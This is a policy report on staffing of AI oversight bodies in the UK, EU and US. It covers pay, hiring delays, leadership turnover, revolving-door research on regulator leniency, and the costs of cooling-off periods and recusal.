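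In September 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. The letter starts from the 36-person team, not the office's total of more than 140, so it asks for more than four times as many people. Even if all 40 contract agents planned for 2027 joined that team, it would have fewer than 80 people, and many of the agents will instead be lawyers or operations staff, or will work in the separate compliance unit.

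The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission said it would. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later Transformer reported just over 125 staff, with plans to add another 35 by the end of 2025. In November 2025 the office was seeking 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme for supervised testing, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The total in June 2026 was "more than 140", the same figure the Commission had given for the office's opening two years earlier.

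CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for about 50 people at an assumed $200,000 each, or about 33 if it spent a third of the money on computing, travel and contractors. Staff paid from other budgets could raise the number somewhat.

| Body | Date | Total staff | Specialist staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | August 2025 | About 250 | About 90 technical staff | £100 million at launch |
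| AI Office | June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | €46.5 million at launch |
| CAISSI | November 2026 | Perhaps 30 to 50, estimated from its budget | | $10 million a year |

The specialist figures are not strictly comparable, because the AI Office may have technical staff outside its safety unit and not everyone in that unit is technical. But AISI's lead is too large to be explained by these differences. It is also more striking given that the AI Office has a law to enforce and AISI does not.

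### Obstacles other than pay

Nationality rules limit whom a body can hire at any salary. AISI is open to almost every nationality, but the AI Office can hire only EU citizens. The AI Office also faces pressure to balance its hiring across the 27 member states, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this was probably an informal political wish, not a rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the European AI talent pool was very small and that many people in it preferred the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. Higher pay might persuade some of them to move.

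Slow hiring loses candidates even when the salary is acceptable, and it tends to lose the best ones first. To use invented figures, if an ordinary candidate has a 20% chance each month of taking another job and an outstanding one has a 40% chance, then 95% of ordinary candidates and 89% of outstanding ones are still available after one week, 51% and 22% after three months, and 26% and 5% after six months. A body that takes six months to decide therefore misses most of the outstanding candidates, just as a body that pays too little does. Faster hiring may also cost less than higher pay.

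A vacancy at the top makes other posts harder to fill, because researchers want to know whom they will work for. Petropoulos and Reddel made this argument in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* in 2024, when the office had gone more than 100 days without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. They contrasted the office with AISI, which within three months of its founding had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier labs.

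Budgets limit hiring by any route. According to Euronews (2024), when the Commission planned the AI Office in early 2024, it expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission, and did not count on additional money in the EU's budget for 2021–27.

In June 2026, the US House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the US centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing the bill's limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments, saying the right numbers were not yet clear. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money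 separately.

The British government is spending more. Its latest Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which gives no separate figure for AISI. AISI's workload is also growing. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, the day before that announcement, AISI warned the Prime Minister in a letter that current safety techniques "have significant limitations". The Prime Minister has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries and assigned it to publish details of new international standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, and extra money will prevent that only if AISI can hire quickly enough to spend it.

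CAISSI shows how much politics can matter. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said the appointment had always been interim, and reports that the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the director of NIST was still running CAISSI too.

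CAISSI's place in government has also become uncertain. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, which carried the story, some critics fear political interference in CAISSI's findings, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more influence and money. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, which probably hurts recruitment because researchers build their careers on published work.

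Pay alone does not explain these difficulties. In its first months the US centre recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, under a similar federal pay ceiling and budget. One recruit is weak evidence about the rest of the staff. Lab salaries have also risen since then, so the pay gap has probably contributed to CAISSI's departures. But higher salaries would help CAISSI little while it has no permanent director and no advertised vacancies.

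## Managing moves between oversight bodies and AI companies

An oversight body that hires from AI companies will also lose people to them. Officials may go easy on a company they hope to join, and recruits may favour their former employer. Most of the research is about people who leave, and nearly all of it comes from US agencies that have nothing to do with AI.

### Does the prospect of a private job make officials lenient?

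Studies of individual agencies have conflicting findings. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined trial lawyers at the SEC, many of whom later join law firms that defend companies against the agency. A lawyer who hopes to join one of these firms has reason to fight hard in court if the firms want skilled litigators, but to hold back if they want someone with friends at the SEC.

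An early version of the study covered 336 lawyers in civil cases from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined defence firms had been more aggressive in referring cases to the Justice Department and in naming chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). But defence firms may simply hire lawyers who were aggressive to begin with. The study also covers only cases that reached court, so it would miss any that an official quietly dropped. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, said that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before cases reached court.

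Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found the opposite among US patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and they were also more generous to other likely employers.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) followed executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015 and identified those who had worked for a financial regulator. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors evidently thought the hire was valuable, but the rise alone does not show whether they expected the firm to benefit from expertise or favours.

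The firms' later behaviour suggests that they hired former regulators for their expertise. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size, partly because they paid lower dividends. These changes did not follow when a firm hired an executive with no regulatory background, or one from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. However, they could see only public enforcement, so they conclude that any trading of favours was "not flagrant".

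### What salaries reveal about officials still in their jobs

All three studies start with people who changed jobs. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found a way to detect the attraction of private jobs to people still in government.

Under US law, for a year after they leave, senior officials may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf, or represent or advise foreign entities. They can still advise a new employer behind the scenes. The restrictions apply to anyone whose basic pay reaches a threshold, about $172,400 in 2021. Bonuses and local pay supplements do not count. Someone who hopes to become a lobbyist therefore has a reason to stay just below the threshold, for example by turning down a promotion.

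Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained almost 22 million yearly pay records for 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they counted the people in each $1,000 salary band. They set aside the salaries around the threshold and fitted a smooth curve to the rest, allowing for the clusters that normally form at the top of each pay grade. The curve estimates how salaries would be distributed without the restriction. If more people earn slightly less than the threshold than the curve predicts, and fewer earn slightly more, some are probably holding their pay down. The width of the gap above the threshold shows how much pay people will give up, and its depth shows how many do so.

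In the simplest version of their model, the largest sacrifice a person will accept is:

share of pay given up = λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is how often private job offers arrive, θ is private pay relative to public pay (adjusted for how much the person values public work), τ is the share of private pay that the restriction would eliminate, r is the discount rate, and μ is the growth rate of pay. If private pay doubles and nothing else changes, people will give up twice as much to protect their option of moving to a private job. This matters for AI because private pay there is unusually high.

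The October 2023 version finds significant clustering at 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC. About half of the affected people respond, and the person only just willing to do so gives up $6,388 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. These estimates changed considerably between drafts. The corresponding figures were 13 agencies, 32% of staff and $7,000 in the March 2023 draft, and 35 agencies, 31% and $11,000 in the July draft. The drafts used different salary ranges and tests of statistical significance. The finding of clustering seems solid, but the estimates of its size depend on the method.

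"About half" refers only to people who would otherwise earn slightly more than the threshold. Just 4.3% of employees at the affected agencies were ever within $5,000 below it.

The best evidence that people keep their pay down to avoid the restriction on their later work comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt from it until 2014. Salaries there clustered below the pay threshold only after the exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those who were better paid.

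Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found signs of leniency. Agencies with clustering issued fewer and less burdensome rules, though these agencies differ from others in many ways. The SEC again provides a better test. Once the restriction applied, attorneys above the threshold had poorer prospects outside government and increased their enforcement activity.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies of the SEC measure different decisions, so their findings could both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. deHaan and colleagues looked at how hard lawyers fought cases already in court, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at how much enforcement work attorneys did. An official could bring fewer cases and still fight each one hard.

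Much depends on who is hiring. A defence firm wants a lawyer who wins, and can judge that from public court records. But a patent applicant benefits directly from a generous examiner and knows who made the decision. Examiners also have a lot of discretion over individual applications, so they can easily do favours that are hard to prove.

The average effect across a whole government may be a poor guide to the effect in a particular job. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior US regulators who moved between government and industry enforced rules more strictly than colleagues who did not.

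AI evaluators resemble both SEC lawyers and patent examiners. Finding a dangerous flaw that a company's own staff missed demonstrates a skill that AI companies pay well for. But evaluators also decide which tests to run and when to stop looking, often in private and while working closely with the company's staff, so a deliberately weak test could look like an honest failure to find anything.

The risk of leniency is probably greatest for officials who decide what happens after a test. An AI Office lawyer who recommends a small fine, or a manager who agrees to soften a published finding, does the company a favour without showing any technical skill. Oversight bodies can reduce this risk by having some staff run the tests and others negotiate with the company. They can also record planned tests so that colleagues can see what an evaluator left out.

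### Moves into and out of AI oversight

The evidence on AI oversight consists of varied individual moves. AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office lost staff and their expertise to AISI in 2025, but because AISI is also a public body, these moves created no obvious commercial conflict. Political officials have also joined AI companies. Liam Booth-Smith, once the Prime Minister's chief of staff, took an external affairs job at Anthropic in 2025.

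The most controversial recent case involves Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He planned to keep a senior public post while working for Anthropic. ARIA funds high-risk science and does not oversee AI companies, so Clifford was not joining a firm he had tested or regulated.

Officials learned of the plan on 31 July 2026, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that Clifford could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. Anthropic announced on 2 September that he was joining. His job was to manage the company's relations with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

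Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

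McDonald let him stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

Recusal (staying out of decisions where one has a conflict of interest) works best when conflicts are rare. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so its chair would have had to withdraw often. The case also suggests that officials should publish safeguards when they announce an appointment, because even good safeguards look weak if Parliament has to ask about them afterwards.

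Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI and was later its chief scientist, before leaving AISI in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he is returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and will start a non-profit to research AI alignment. He calls AISI his favourite job to date and plans to keep advising it.

Pay does not explain Irving's move to his non-profit, and a higher salary would probably not have prevented it. A ban on joining AI companies would not have applied. AISI keeps some of his expertise because he remains an adviser, but he should declare any money his non-profit receives from AISI or AI companies.

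### The rules that apply now

AISI's staff are civil servants, so Britain's Business Appointment Rules can apply to them for up to two years after they leave. Senior staff need permission to take an outside job. More junior staff need it in some cases, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer. The government can approve the job, delay it or forbid the person to lobby.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith weighed his decisions in office and the information and influence he could offer Anthropic. The government closed the committee in October 2025 and gave its work on senior civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. Breaking the rules is not a crime, so compliance depends heavily on people's concern for their reputation.

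Under the EU Staff Regulations, former AI Office staff must tell the European Commission about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job or set conditions if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the EU's interests. The regulations also bar senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues for 12 months. These rules apply in adapted form to contract agents.

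US criminal law bars CAISI's staff from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. After they leave, it permanently bars them from lobbying the government on another party's behalf over a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally. For two years, the ban also covers specific matters they were responsible for in their last year. A testing agreement with a named company would probably count as a specific matter, but general guidance on testing would not.

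The one-year ban on contacting a former agency affects few of CAISSI's technical staff. USDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) gives the ban's current threshold as $197,220 in basic pay. NIST's salary ceiling is just below that, at $197,200, and includes local supplements that do not count towards the threshold. If Congress let CAISSI pay a few experts higher basic salaries, the ban would cover them, but paying retention bonuses would not trigger it.

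Earlier presidents added stricter limits by making appointees sign an ethics pledge. President Trump has let those limits lapse (Headley, 2026, *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse*). *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left* (Shaw, 2026) found several former officials already lobbying their old agencies, including one who had run oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until the spring.

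### Safeguards for people who come from AI companies

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. A recruit lists their shares, former employers and any promise of a future job. The list achieves little unless a manager uses it to decide what the recruit may work on.

Shares in AI companies are the hardest problem. Someone who owns Anthropic shares has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic and harsh with OpenAI, so keeping them away from Anthropic's models does not remove the conflict. Selling the shares would remove it, but can be very expensive. If a recruit sells £500,000 of shares that then double in value, they miss a gain worth more than five years' pay at £95,000. The US government lets officials who have to sell assets delay the capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in approved funds or government bonds. A similar rule for AISI would remove one cost of joining without raising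 salaries.

Recusal burdens the oversight body more than the recruit, because it reduces the number of staff who can test a given company's models. Suppose a team of nine evaluators has three people from each of three labs, and nobody may test a former employer's models. Six people can then test each lab's models. If six of the nine come from the same lab, only three can test that lab's models, and the people who know its systems best are excluded. An oversight body therefore has a practical reason to recruit from several companies and from universities.

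It is hard to know how long recusal should last. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) studied SEC staff who had come from industry. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* suggests that professional loyalties can outlast the usual one- or two-year restrictions and extend beyond a former employer. These loyalties weaken as people gain experience in government. Similarly, when Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now blames that view partly on "AI lab blinders".

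Secondees need tighter limits because they will return to their employer. A company secondee at AISI could help design tests or build evaluation software, but should not see a competitor's unreleased models or security arrangements. That restriction makes the secondee less useful, because current industry knowledge helps most in testing new models. US law largely avoids this problem because companies cannot lend staff to CAISI under the usual secondment scheme. Academics can still have consulting work or research grants from AI companies, so they need to disclose these ties.

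### The price of a cooling-off period

A cooling-off period makes a public job less valuable to anyone who might later want to work in industry. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that such laws discouraged people from running for US state legislatures. The Cato Institute counts 39 states that had passed such a law by March 2025.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues expect a much smaller effect on the federal workforce. In their model, extending the one-year restriction to two years reduces the supply of staff by 0.13% and leniency by 0.5%. Abolishing the restriction raises recruitment by 0.2% and leniency by 1.7%. The effects are small partly because people can avoid the restriction by staying below the salary threshold. An oversight body could prevent that by basing its rules on a person's duties instead of their pay.

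A restriction on contact with former colleagues would barely affect AI evaluators, because a researcher who joins a lab to train models has no need to lobby the people they used to work with. It would seriously limit someone who takes a job in government relations, and it is most useful in those cases. A ban on joining an AI company at all would burden researchers far more than a restriction on contact.

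Suppose a researcher earns £145,000 at AISI and thinks there is an even chance of leaving after two years for a lab that pays £260,000. A six-month ban on joining the lab, with no other work in the meantime, would cost £130,000 in lost pay. At even odds, the expected cost is £65,000, or £32,500 for each year at AISI, which is equivalent to a 22% pay cut.

AISI could reduce that cost by continuing to pay people while they wait. The table assumes that 15 technical staff, all on these salaries, leave for labs each year.

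| Length of ban | Researcher's loss, unpaid | Researcher's loss if AISI keeps paying | Yearly cost to AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £65,000 | £28,750 | £0.5 million |
| 6 months | £130,000 | £57,500 | £1.1 million |
| 12 months | £260,000 | £115,000 | £2.2 million |

Six months of pay for each leaver would cost less than 2% of AISI's estimated £59 million budget. The EU similarly pays its commissioners an allowance for six months to two years after they leave office. Voters may dislike paying people who are about to earn much more elsewhere, but the alternative is to pay everyone higher salaries or to recruit fewer people who have good offers.

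A short ban makes the most sense for people who know a company's secrets and want to join a competitor. Details of an unreleased model lose much of their value once the model is public, so the ban could end when the companies release the models the person tested. A year-long ban would damage a researcher's skills more, by keeping them away from the newest systems, and might protect little extra information.

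A paid waiting period protects confidential information better than it prevents leniency, because staff can still take a job at the lab when it ends. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that stronger internal governance may do more than longer restrictions. At an AI oversight body, a second evaluator could repeat some of the tests, particularly when the first has started talking to a lab about a job.
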